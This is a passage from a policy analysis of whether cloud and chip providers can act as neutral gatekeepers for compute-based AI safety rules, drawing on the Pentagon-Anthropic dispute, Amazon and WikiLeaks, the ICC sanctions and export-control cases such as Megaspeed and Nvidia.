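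Google finished its Maven contract and declined further business, and Palantir and other contractors continued the program. People often cite this as a case of a technology company standing up to the military, though Google wasn't enforcing a rule, since the Pentagon had broken none. Declining a renewal is much easier than stopping a customer in the middle of its work, because the customer has time to find a replacement and no reason to sue.

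Google removed the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Two of its senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together, including on national security. Their argument may be persuasive, but Google changed the rule without anyone's permission. In 2026, it agreed to run AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

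Employees have also lost influence. The Maven petition worked within months, but Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Nimbus in April 2024. A scheme that relies on a provider's staff to object would be weaker now than in 2018.

### From terms of service to training rules

The Microsoft case is the only one of the three in which a provider stopped a defense customer from breaking its rules. It shows that a hyperscaler will sometimes enforce its rules, at least when the evidence is public, little revenue is at stake and the customer is foreign. Israel can cancel contracts, but it doesn't license Microsoft's American data centers or its chip exports. Washington has more ways to retaliate, as Anthropic learned in 2026 when it refused to drop its limits on the Pentagon's use of its models.

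In all three cases, the company wrote the conditions itself and could interpret them, adjust them for a valued customer or delete them. A provider could not, however, sign away a legal limit on training runs in a contract, and a manager under pressure from a general could say that the law left no choice. This would help only if the law covered the general's agency. If the law had a broad national security exemption, the provider could rely only on its own terms of service.

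There is a case for giving providers this role despite the weak record. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, points out that courts tend to defer to governments on national security and that watchdogs inside the security services are unreliable, especially after a disaster like the October 7 attacks. A company that owns the infrastructure may then be the only outsider able to stop an abusive program. Berger also worries that a private firm could abruptly cut off an agency that depends on it for lawful work, and suggests that lawmakers consider whether the US government should have a say in such decisions. That might add a useful check when the customer is foreign, but when the customer is American, it would give the customer's own government a say in whether the provider may enforce the rule.

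Berger also expects that security agencies may stop relying on private providers, particularly foreign ones, if cut-offs become common. An agency that builds its own data center has no provider to count its chip-hours, so a scheme that is very strict with defense customers could cover less of their training.

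## Cutting off a customer at the government's request

A provider that can stop a dangerous training run can also stop a harmless one because an official dislikes the customer. Suppose the US government wants a cloud company to stop renting chips to a foreign university. It could issue an order under a statute, which the company must obey but can challenge in court. An official could instead telephone and ask, with no legal power to insist, and the call may leave only a note in someone's files. Or the company could drop the university unprompted because it expects the government to be pleased, which would leave no evidence of government involvement.

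Real cases are harder to classify. In February 2026 the Pentagon made an announcement that applied to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It was worded as an order but had no statutory basis.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance with those limits in place. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

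According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives on February 24, 2026, that their concerns were understandable, and gave them three days to accept the new terms. If they refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

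Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted on X that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Formal designations under two laws followed in early March.

Hegseth's post was the most serious of these measures for the cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all suppliers under JWCC, and all three rented computing power to Anthropic and sold access to Claude. Taken literally, the post required them to switch off the chips Anthropic used to train and run its models. Anthropic, which had broken no law, would have lost most of its compute because of a contract dispute with one customer.

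| Measure | What it demanded | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive | Federal agencies stop using Anthropic's technology | A California judge barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's post | Military contractors stop all business with Anthropic | The same judge struck it down |
| Designation under section 3252 of the law on the armed forces | No Anthropic products in the Pentagon's national security systems | The same judge struck it down |
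| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | No Anthropic products in the Pentagon's information systems, including through contractors | An appeals court in Washington upheld it |

### What the three providers did

The day after the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic, Microsoft said in a statement to CNN, carried by the Missouri television station KQ2, that its lawyers had concluded Claude could stay available to every customer except the Pentagon, and that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense. Google and Amazon took the same position. According to The Decoder, Google kept offering Claude through Vertex AI, and Amazon through Bedrock and GovCloud, its cloud region for government work. Amazon also said it was helping customers move their Pentagon work from Claude to other models on its cloud. None of the three appears to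 have cut off Anthropic's access to chips.

The cloud providers had good legal grounds for obeying the formal designation and disregarding the much broader post. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a public statement that the Pentagon's letter covered only the use of Claude as a "direct part of" military contracts (Fortune, 2026). But Hegseth had not withdrawn the post, and at a hearing in March the government's lawyer declined to accept a court order against it. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, noted that the Pentagon could enforce the post without any statute, by quietly declining to give future contracts to companies that ignored it. A provider that lost its next bid would have trouble proving that this was the reason.

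The three companies therefore took some risk, but obeying the post would probably have cost them much more. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, about a hundred times the $291 million that the Pentagon had obligated to Microsoft under JWCC by September 2026. Amazon and Google had each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. The episode is good evidence that hyperscalers will resist an unlawful demand to drop a very valuable customer, but weak evidence of how they would treat a foreign research group that rents 1,000 chips.

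Other companies were more cautious. The Decoder reported that some defense contractors told their employees to switch to alternatives. According to Lin's ruling, one of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the risks of being associated with it. Several law firms suggested that contractors reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. The pressure eased on March 26, when Lin issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the government from carrying out the measures at issue in the case.

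### Two courts disagree

On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had violated section 3252. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after the public announcement. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract with Anthropic, although Pentagon rules assign such risk assessments to the under secretary for intelligence. He counted the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. A day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

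The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on September 25 by a vote of two to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulation. The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object.

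The dispute over notice shows that a formal procedure may give little protection. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that a determination dated March 3 had reached it only on March 19. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the law gave the company 60 days to petition the court. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed its own decision on June 3. Anthropic could object, but the designation was already in force, and in April the appeals court had refused to suspend it while the case continued.

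The two courts also applied different statutes. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The Supply Chain Security Act has a similar list of harmful acts, but the D.C. Circuit held that they need not involve bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "deny" to mean only "to decline to grant or allow". (CCIA is a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google.) In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress meant deceptive, intentional subversion. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk once it is willing and able to enforce contract limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

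Henderson's description fits a compute provider better than it fits Anthropic. Lin found that Anthropic could not shut down or alter Claude once the Pentagon had it. A cloud provider runs the machines and can stop a job at any time, so one that insisted on its right to suspend suspicious training runs might be given the same label. The provider would be safer if federal law required the suspension, because the Pentagon complained that Anthropic's terms restricted it more than the law did.

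The government's concern is reasonable up to a point. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that the Pentagon cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses of its product. Claude had until recently been the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026), so a refusal at the wrong moment could have been serious. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the court's majority worried about models "shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. But the Pentagon could meet this concern by buying from someone else, without needing Amazon to stop renting chips to Anthropic for civilian work. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to switch suppliers, and Amodei had offered to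 help.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. In the meantime, the designation under the Supply Chain Security Act stands. Lin's ruling against the other three measures leaves the cloud companies free to do civilian business with Anthropic.

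### Amazon and WikiLeaks

Amazon faced much less formal pressure in 2010. WikiLeaks had begun publishing secret American diplomatic cables and moved its site to Amazon's servers to withstand attacks by hackers. On November 30, the staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, questioned Amazon about the site. Amazon removed it the next day. Lieberman also called on other hosting companies to boycott WikiLeaks, according to Kyiv Post's *Amazon blocks out WikiLeaks, but denies US pressure*. A senator has no power to order a company to drop a customer, so this was at most an informal request.

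Amazon denied that the inquiry had influenced it, calling reports of a government role "inaccurate" in a statement reproduced in Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010). It said WikiLeaks had broken several of its terms of service. The terms required customers to own or control the rights to what they published and prohibited content that would injure anyone. Amazon argued that WikiLeaks did not own the cables and could not have redacted 250,000 of them carefully enough to protect the people they named.

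Both grounds are open to question. American copyright law does not protect documents written by federal officials, so it isn't obvious whose rights WikiLeaks had infringed. WikiLeaks had published only about 300 cables by then, and James Ball, a volunteer for the group, said newspapers had redacted all of them. WikiLeaks accused Amazon of lying about its reasons (*WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying*, 2010).

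The timing suggests that the call mattered but doesn't prove it. Amazon said it did not screen customers in advance, so it may have first looked closely at the site because of the publicity, then concluded in good faith that its terms prohibited the content. To determine whether the call influenced the decision, an outsider would need Amazon's internal messages or a comparable customer that no senator had complained about.

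Amazon also had little defense business to protect at the time, since it did not win its first large CIA cloud contract until 2013. If the Senate inquiry did influence the decision, then a provider can be too willing to obey the government even without military contracts.

The Supreme Court has since limited such pressure, holding in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone for their views. New York's financial regulator had allegedly pressed insurers to stop doing business with the gun-rights group. The ruling would help an American developer that could show that officials had threatened its cloud provider because of something the developer had said. It would do little for a customer that never learns of the government's call, or for a foreign laboratory, because foreign organizations abroad have no First Amendment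 rights.

### The prosecutor's email

In the case of the International Criminal Court (ICC), the US government did use a formal legal power. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The sanctions barred American companies from providing services to Khan without a license. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider.

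Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, disputed a common interpretation of the story in June, saying the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. A spokesperson said Microsoft had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. The two versions are compatible if Khan lost his account while the rest of the court kept theirs. It is unclear from Microsoft's wording who disconnected him and whether the court had a real choice.

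The sanctions were also legally ambiguous. They named Khan, but Microsoft's customer was the court, so a company could read them as covering any account he used or only services he bought himself. A company facing heavy penalties for a mistake will usually choose the broader reading. In Anthropic's case, the hyperscalers chose the narrow reading, which also protected their revenue.

Other companies faced similar decisions. Washington sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, in August 2025. He told *Le Monde* that he had lost his accounts with Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal. That October, the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

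### Europe's search for other suppliers

European governments had begun to worry about American providers before Khan lost his email. In March 2025 the Dutch parliament called on the government to reduce its dependence on American cloud companies. In April Microsoft tried to reassure European governments by promising to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to write that promise into its contracts with them. The commitment was useful, but Microsoft would still have to obey the order if it lost in court.

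Microsoft acknowledged a similar limit two months later. Questioned by a French senator, the legal director of its French subsidiary said under oath that he could not guarantee the company would never give French citizens' data to the US government without France's consent.

Several European governments have started to reduce their reliance on American technology companies. Denmark's digital ministry announced in June 2025 that it would replace Microsoft's office software. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving its civil servants' email off Microsoft's system that autumn. In October the European Commission invited bids for up to €180 million of "sovereign" cloud services and included exposure to foreign law among the criteria. France said in January 2026 that its civil servants would stop using Teams and Zoom for video calls by 2027.

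The American companies have responded with separate European services. Amazon opened one in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026, with its own management and staff in the European Union. This would make it harder for an American official to have a customer cut off by calling headquarters, but the parent company is still under American jurisdiction.

Most of these moves concern email, documents and storage, which are much easier to replace than tens of thousands of AI chips. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that European providers had about 15 percent of the European cloud market. A European developer that wants to train a very large model may therefore have to keep renting from an American hyperscaler, even if the developer's government distrusts that provider.

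The distrust could still weaken a safety scheme. Egan and Heim wanted other countries to adopt matching rules, but governments will be less willing to do so if they think American providers will use the same checks to carry out US foreign policy. A developer remains under supervision if it moves to a European provider with equivalent duties, but may escape it by moving to a country without such duties or building its own data center.

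### What neutrality requires

A provider is neutral if it decides whether to refuse or stop service by applying a published rule to what customers have done, regardless of who they are or what officials think of them. Suppose two developers each start a training run above the reporting threshold without notifying the regulator. One works for the Pentagon and the other has publicly refused to. A neutral provider would ask both the same questions, give them the same time to answer, and suspend both runs if neither has a good explanation.

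With *published grounds* for termination, a customer knows in advance what could get it cut off. Amazon's terms were public in 2010, but they banned content that may injure someone, which is broad enough to cover many unwelcome customers. A provider has less room to interpret a limit stated in FLOP than a duty to avoid "harmful" training.

Checking whether a provider applies *the same rule for all customers* requires comparing how it treats different customers who break that rule. Even if WikiLeaks broke a rule, that would not show that Amazon was neutral if it left alone other customers who had broken the same rule. Outsiders usually cannot make this comparison, because providers don't publish their refusals or the cases they let pass.

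*Notice* means telling the customer, before the cut-off where possible, which rule it has broken and on what evidence. One exception is when a warning would let the customer copy out a dangerous model and leave. In such cases, the provider can suspend the run first, keep the partly trained model intact, and explain immediately after. A customer that turns out to be innocent then loses some time but not its work.

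An appeal is a review by someone who did not make the original decision. In Anthropic's case, the official who assessed the risk was also negotiating the contract, and the Pentagon itself decided whether to reconsider. A cloud provider's appeal process would be equally weak if appeals went to the manager of its federal sales team.

Neutrality has drawbacks. A customer that knows the exact rule can stay just below the limit, and equal treatment takes staff time that a provider might prefer to spend on its most suspicious customers. A provider can still check some customers more often, as long as the reason is a published risk factor, such as hidden ownership, and not an official's dislike of the customer.

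The usual reply is that a gatekeeper enforcing national law is supposed to follow the government. Elected officials answer to voters and courts, while cloud executives answer mainly to shareholders. The D.C. Circuit reasoned this way when it left the balancing of risks to "the President and the Secretary of War". The argument is convincing for an order under a valid statute. If Microsoft could choose which sanctions to obey, it would be conducting its own foreign policy. A provider that applies an unfair sanctions law equally to everyone is still neutral, and the government is responsible for the unfairness.

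The argument does not extend to everything an official wants. Lieberman was one senator and could not have ordered the removal of WikiLeaks. Hegseth held high office, but Congress had set conditions for excluding a supplier and had never authorized him to ban contractors from all business with one. A provider that cut off Anthropic's access to chips would have been doing what an official wanted without the law requiring it.

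It is harder to decide what to do when an order may or may not be lawful. Two courts took about six months to rule on the measures against Anthropic, and they disagreed. A provider can obey the narrowest reasonable reading of the order, tell the customer, and ask a court to decide, which is roughly what Microsoft promised its European customers. If an official says there is no time for a written order, the provider could suspend the run for a few days and resume service if no written order arrives.

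The reply is least persuasive to customers abroad. Danes cannot vote in American elections, yet a Danish ministry could lose service under an order that is lawful in the United States. Published rules and a fair appeal would protect the ministry from a nervous provider, but not from the American government.

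## What export control enforcement shows about suppliers the government needs

American exporters have screened foreign customers for decades, and the government fines those that get it wrong. Export controls are therefore the closest real test of whether officials are lenient with companies they depend on. The comparison is imperfect because an exporter mainly has to keep goods away from forbidden buyers, while a compute provider under a safety scheme would also have to monitor what permitted customers do with the chips.

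### From a red flag to a settlement

A case often begins with a red flag, BIS's term for a sign that a sale may be illegal. BIS's published examples include a buyer who won't say what a product is for, or who declines the installation that normally comes with it. A seller who notices a red flag has to resolve the doubt before going ahead.

Suppose a cloud provider misses the signs and supplies $10 million of restricted equipment and services to a company on the Entity List without a license. An engineer notices a year later. The provider's lawyers then start an internal review: they stop the service, preserve emails, look for similar orders and find out who knew. At the end, the provider must decide whether to tell BIS. Disclosure is voluntary, and the reward is a smaller fine. BIS starts from a base penalty, which it then adjusts for things like cooperation and past offenses. For a single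 $10 million transaction, the base penalty would be:

| | The company disclosed it | BIS found out some other way |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary violation | Up to $5 million | Up to $10 million |
| Egregious violation | Up to $10 million | Up to $20 million |

If fines were at the top of each range, a company that cared only about the fine would disclose an ordinary violation if it thought BIS had more than a 50 percent chance of finding out. BIS announced in 2023 that it would count deliberately hiding a significant violation against a company. If silence turns an ordinary case into an egregious one, that threshold drops to 25 percent, because the company would be risking a $20 million fine to avoid a $5 million one. Either way, voluntary disclosure works only if companies believe that BIS can catch them.

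Most corporate cases end in a settlement in which the company pays a fine, agrees to audits, and may have part of the fine suspended if it spends that money on compliance. The government can separately debar a company for misconduct, which excludes it from government contracts, usually for up to three years. One agency normally takes the lead for the whole government, often the one that buys the most from the company. For a hyperscaler with large military contracts, the Pentagon might therefore have to decide whether to exclude its own supplier.

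### Chinese customers in American clouds

None of this applied to renting out chips before November 2026, because the law did not treat renting as an export. The earlier years show how providers behaved when they were free to choose.

In 2024 Reuters reviewed more than 50 Chinese tender documents from the previous year and found at least 11 state-linked entities that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services, according to VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*. Four of them named Amazon Web Services and went through Chinese intermediaries, so Amazon's direct customer was a reseller.

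Some of the purchases were small. Shenzhen University spent $27,996 on servers with Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, which would rent about ten chips for a month at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. Sichuan University bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. An institute of the University of Science and Technology of China issued a much larger tender, for 500 servers with eight A100s each. Those 4,000 chips total about 20,000,000 TPP, well above the 12,000,000 threshold in the November 2026 rule. A Chinese computing center filled the order, but Reuters could not find out whose cloud it used. The US government added the university to the Entity List in May 2024, a month after the procurement document appeared, so a check against the list at the time of the order would not have flagged it.

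A tender shows that someone wanted to buy but doesn't prove that a provider delivered. Zhejiang Lab had planned to rent from Amazon but told Reuters that it had not gone through with the purchase. The review probably also missed many buyers, since private companies and military units have less reason to publish their orders.

Amazon replied that it complied with all applicable US laws, and Reuters did not show otherwise. But Amazon had sales teams for Chinese clients and had used Chinese-language advertising to promote access to leading AI models. VOA reported that after Reuters asked about this, Amazon added notes to dozens of posts saying that some services were not available in its China regions, and removed several promotional posts.

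Amazon already supplied cloud services to the CIA, the NSA and the Pentagon. If defense business made providers much choosier about foreign customers, Amazon should have shown the effect. The tenders suggest that the effect was weak, at least for small, legal sales through resellers.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia

The Megaspeed case involves far more chips, and the supplier's main interest was commercial. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was one of Nvidia's largest customers in the region. Senator Cotton's office (2025) called it a spin-off of a Chinese cloud company and asked the Commerce Department to act. *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that a Megaspeed affiliate bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment. American investigators suspect that Megaspeed passed advanced chips to China, but the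 company says its business is legitimate and lawful.

Nvidia rarely sells directly to a company like Megaspeed. It sells chips to server makers, which sell servers to the data center, so it faces the same problem as a cloud provider that works through resellers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in December 2026 that smuggling was hard to control because it probably came from a "customer's customer's customer", according to *Nvidia is probing its ex-sales chief for his relationship* (Gerut, 2026).

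#### What Nvidia checked

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers in June, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. Huang dated that decision to July and said Nvidia made it because Megaspeed had refused to let Nvidia's compliance staff look inside some boxes during a visit, according to Forlini's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes* (2026).

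Nvidia's 2025 ban on Megaspeed appears to be what the system intends, a refusal prompted by a red flag, but it came about a year after the government's investigation began and may not have stopped the chips. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes trade records, examined by Bloomberg, that show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips into Malaysia in November 2025, worth about $787 million. Even at the 36,000 TPP of the older B200, that shipment would be more than fifty times the threshold in the November rule. The imports don't prove that Nvidia broke its own ban, since a server maker may have bought the chips earlier or hidden where they were going. They suggest that a supplier's refusal has limited effect when other companies handle the delivery.

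Nvidia's reports to the government also had gaps. Bloomberg found that Nvidia's count of chips sold to Megaspeed through partners was 50,000 too low. Nvidia told the government that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. In November 2025 Nvidia said that its inventory checks had found everything in place and that the government had told it that it did not need to cut Megaspeed off. This seems inconsistent with its later statement that it had banned all sales five months before.

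#### An undisclosed relationship

In the fall of 2026 it emerged that Huang had had a relationship with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, who is not related to him. Some American officials suspected her of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies and Reuters could not verify. According to The Straits Times, Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that she had committed offenses over server purchases, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role.

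The relationship matters for gatekeeping because it gave the head of the supplier a personal interest in a customer his own staff were supposed to check. Huang testified that it lasted from late 2024 to early 2026, so it overlapped with the government's investigation and Nvidia's ban. This was plainly a conflict of interest. Whether the conflict changed a decision is less clear, because Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, cut Megaspeed off while the relationship continued, and Huang said he learned the reason only in December 2026.

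On December 4, Nvidia said it was investigating possible export control violations, re-examining some shipments in Taiwan and filing its quarterly accounts late because of weak internal controls. It was also looking into its former sales chief's unreported relationship with a former sales leader at the server maker Super Micro. Gerut reports that staff had raised concerns about him through the company's hotline, but that these never reached the right people. In March, the Justice Department had separately charged three men tied to Super Micro, including a co-founder, with smuggling, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

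#### How the government treated Nvidia

In August 2025 Teter emailed the BIS agents on the case to say that Jeffrey Kessler, the senior Commerce official above them, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet Teter and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to handle the case by the book. Some officials thought the contact could taint the investigation. The Justice Department then asked BIS to pause its work and took over the case. Stanciuc (2026) relays this New York Times account in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*.

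A company's lawyer had approached the investigators and mentioned a senior official's name, and their work then stopped. But there is an innocent explanation. The Justice Department normally leads criminal cases, and its involvement could make the matter more serious for Megaspeed. The two departments' joint statement presents the transfer that way. No charges were public as of December 1, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

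The delay in blacklisting Megaspeed is more telling. Four departments had wanted it on the Entity List for months, but the Commerce Department controls the list. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Commerce added the company and six affiliates only on November 23, 2026, after weeks of headlines. Officials had already inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive in 2025, so they had little reason to leave it unlisted to avoid alerting it, as investigators sometimes prefer to do.

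Huang resigned on November 12. President Trump had urged him two days earlier to fight for his job, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026). The rule on data center customers came within days. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang the day Megaspeed went on the list.

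Nvidia mattered to the government because of its place in the AI industry and the stock market, and because Huang was close to the President. The Pentagon's budget had little to do with it. The government also had a financial interest, since Trump had announced in December 2025 that the United States would take 25 percent of H200 sales to China. At the Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren asked why the government had let Huang put profit ahead of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Her question was also an accusation against Huang, but it applies to any supplier of that size. A scheme that barred defense contractors from acting as gatekeepers could still have chosen Nvidia as one.

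### How much BIS can check

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2024 and fewer than 600 employees to write the rules, process licenses and investigate violations worldwide. Megaspeed's imports in November 2025 alone cost four times as much as BIS spent in fiscal 2024. For some time, only one BIS export control officer, an official posted abroad to inspect buyers, covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

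Congress raised BIS's budget to about $235 million for fiscal 2026. David Peters, the head of export enforcement, told a House committee in February that the government was doing more against chip smuggling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). BIS's work has also grown, because the November rule requires it to judge who rents large amounts of computing power in foreign data centers, which is harder than counting shipments.

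A small agency has to rely on the companies it supervises. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked Nvidia how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and Nvidia's answer was 50,000 too low. A compute regulator would similarly rely on hyperscalers' usage records. With few inspectors, it would have trouble telling an honest mistake from deliberate misreporting to help a customer.

Low capacity can also look like favoritism. If BIS takes two years on a case against an important company, officials may be protecting the company, or they may have too few staff to move faster. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how long BIS takes on similar cases against unimportant companies.

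### What companies paid

Seven well-known settlements allow a rough comparison between cloud companies, other technology suppliers and defense contractors.

| Company and year | Violation | Penalty | Share of a year's revenue | Government contracts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2020 | Retail sales to people in Crimea, Iran and Syria, and to some embassies | $134,523 | Less than 0.001% | Kept them and won more |
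| Microsoft, 2023 | Software and services for customers in Russia, Crimea, Cuba, Iran and Syria | About $3.3 million | 0.002% | Kept them |
| Seagate, 2023 | 7.4 million hard drives for Huawei | $300 million | 4% | No known debarment |
| Cadence, 2025 | Chip design tools for a Chinese military university | About $140 million | 3% | No known debarment |
| ITT, 2007 | Night-vision data sent to China, Singapore and Britain | $100 million | 1% | Kept them under an agreement with the Army |
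| Boeing, 2024 | Military aircraft data that workers in China downloaded, among others | $51 million | Less than 0.1% | Kept them and won a new fighter jet |
| RTX, 2024 | 750 violations, including controlled data on laptops taken to Russia and Iran | $200 million | 0.25% | Kept them |

The cloud companies' fines were tiny, but neither case involved renting out chips. Amazon's fine was for sales through its online shop, where screening software missed addresses that spelled Crimea with a K. The sales came to about $269,000. The Treasury Department, which enforces sanctions, fined Amazon half that amount because the company had disclosed the sales and the department did not consider them egregious. The legal maximum was more than $1 billion.

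Microsoft's case is closer to the work of a compute provider. It sold software through resellers and often did not know who the final customer was. Its screening also missed some names written in Cyrillic. According to the Treasury, after Microsoft turned down one sanctioned Russian company, some Microsoft employees in Russia used a false name to get that company's orders through. As with Unit 8200, local staff knew more about the customer than headquarters did. In all, Microsoft's sales to sanctioned customers came to about $12 million over seven years.

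Seagate's and Cadence's conduct was worse. When the United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2020, the other two makers of hard drives stopped supplying it. Seagate kept selling, and its fine was about 27 percent of the $1.1 billion in drives it sold to Huawei. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary supplied a university that the government had listed for its work on supercomputers used in nuclear weapons research, with some of the sales made under another name. Cadence pleaded guilty and paid about three times the $45 million it had received from the sales.

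ITT's case is the clearest example of a punishment designed around the government's needs. When it pleaded guilty, ITT was one of very few makers of night-vision equipment for American soldiers. Prosecutors let it put $50 million of the penalty toward developing better night-vision technology, which the government would have the right to share with ITT's competitors. The State Department barred the night-vision division from exporting for three years but allowed exceptions for work the military needed. The Army agreed, on behalf of the whole government, not to debar the company.

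The deal was a sensible way to protect soldiers who needed the equipment. It also meant a company convicted of a crime against military security spent half its penalty on research for its own main customer. The condition about sharing the technology was the best part, because it could make the Army less dependent on ITT.

The State Department also suspended $24 million of Boeing's penalty and $100 million of RTX's, on condition that the companies spend the money on compliance. Whether that was lenient depends on how much they would have spent on compliance anyway. RTX agreed to pay more than $950 million that October to settle separate bribery and pricing cases, but kept its contracts.

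### What seven cases can show

Seagate and Cadence paid much larger penalties relative to revenue than the three defense contractors did. Voluntary disclosure explains this difference at least as well as favoritism toward defense contractors does. Amazon, Microsoft, Boeing and RTX all disclosed their violations themselves and paid 0.25 percent of revenue or less. Seagate and Cadence, which did not disclose theirs, paid 3 or 4 percent.

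In any case, the offenses differ too much for a fair comparison. Seagate knowingly sold more than a billion dollars' worth of goods to one company, while many of RTX's violations came from misclassifying parts and data. Three departments imposed the fines under different laws. Fines as a share of revenue are also a poor measure of harshness, since almost any penalty for Amazon would look trivial. A fair test would compare companies with and without defense business that had committed similar violations, and these seven famous cases don't include a good pair.

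The contracts are no more informative. None of the seven companies is known to have been debarred, so they can't be compared on that basis. Officials may spare all large companies, or they may think a company is safe to buy from once it has paid a penalty and reformed.

The table also leaves out cases that officials dropped or never opened. If the government protects companies it needs, it could do so most easily at that stage, before there is a fine to compare.

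### Whether large contractors escape debarment

In the 2011 article *FCPA Sanctions: Too Big to Debar?*, Drury Stevenson and Nicholas Wagoner criticized the government for rarely debarring large contractors that had bribed foreign officials. They thought fines alone would not deter companies that could treat them as a cost of doing business.

Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, replied that this misunderstands what debarment is for. Under federal rules, its purpose is to protect the government from unreliable suppliers, not to punish them. An official has to decide whether the company is responsible now. A large company can dismiss the managers involved, hire compliance staff and accept a monitor, so by the time of the review it can often make a good case that it is responsible. A small firm usually can't replace an owner who committed fraud.

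Tillipman is right about the law, but the result still favors large companies. Two companies can commit the same offense, and the one that can afford a large compliance department keeps its contracts. An official who fears losing a supplier can also reach the same decision as one who believes in the reforms, and may give the same written reasons.

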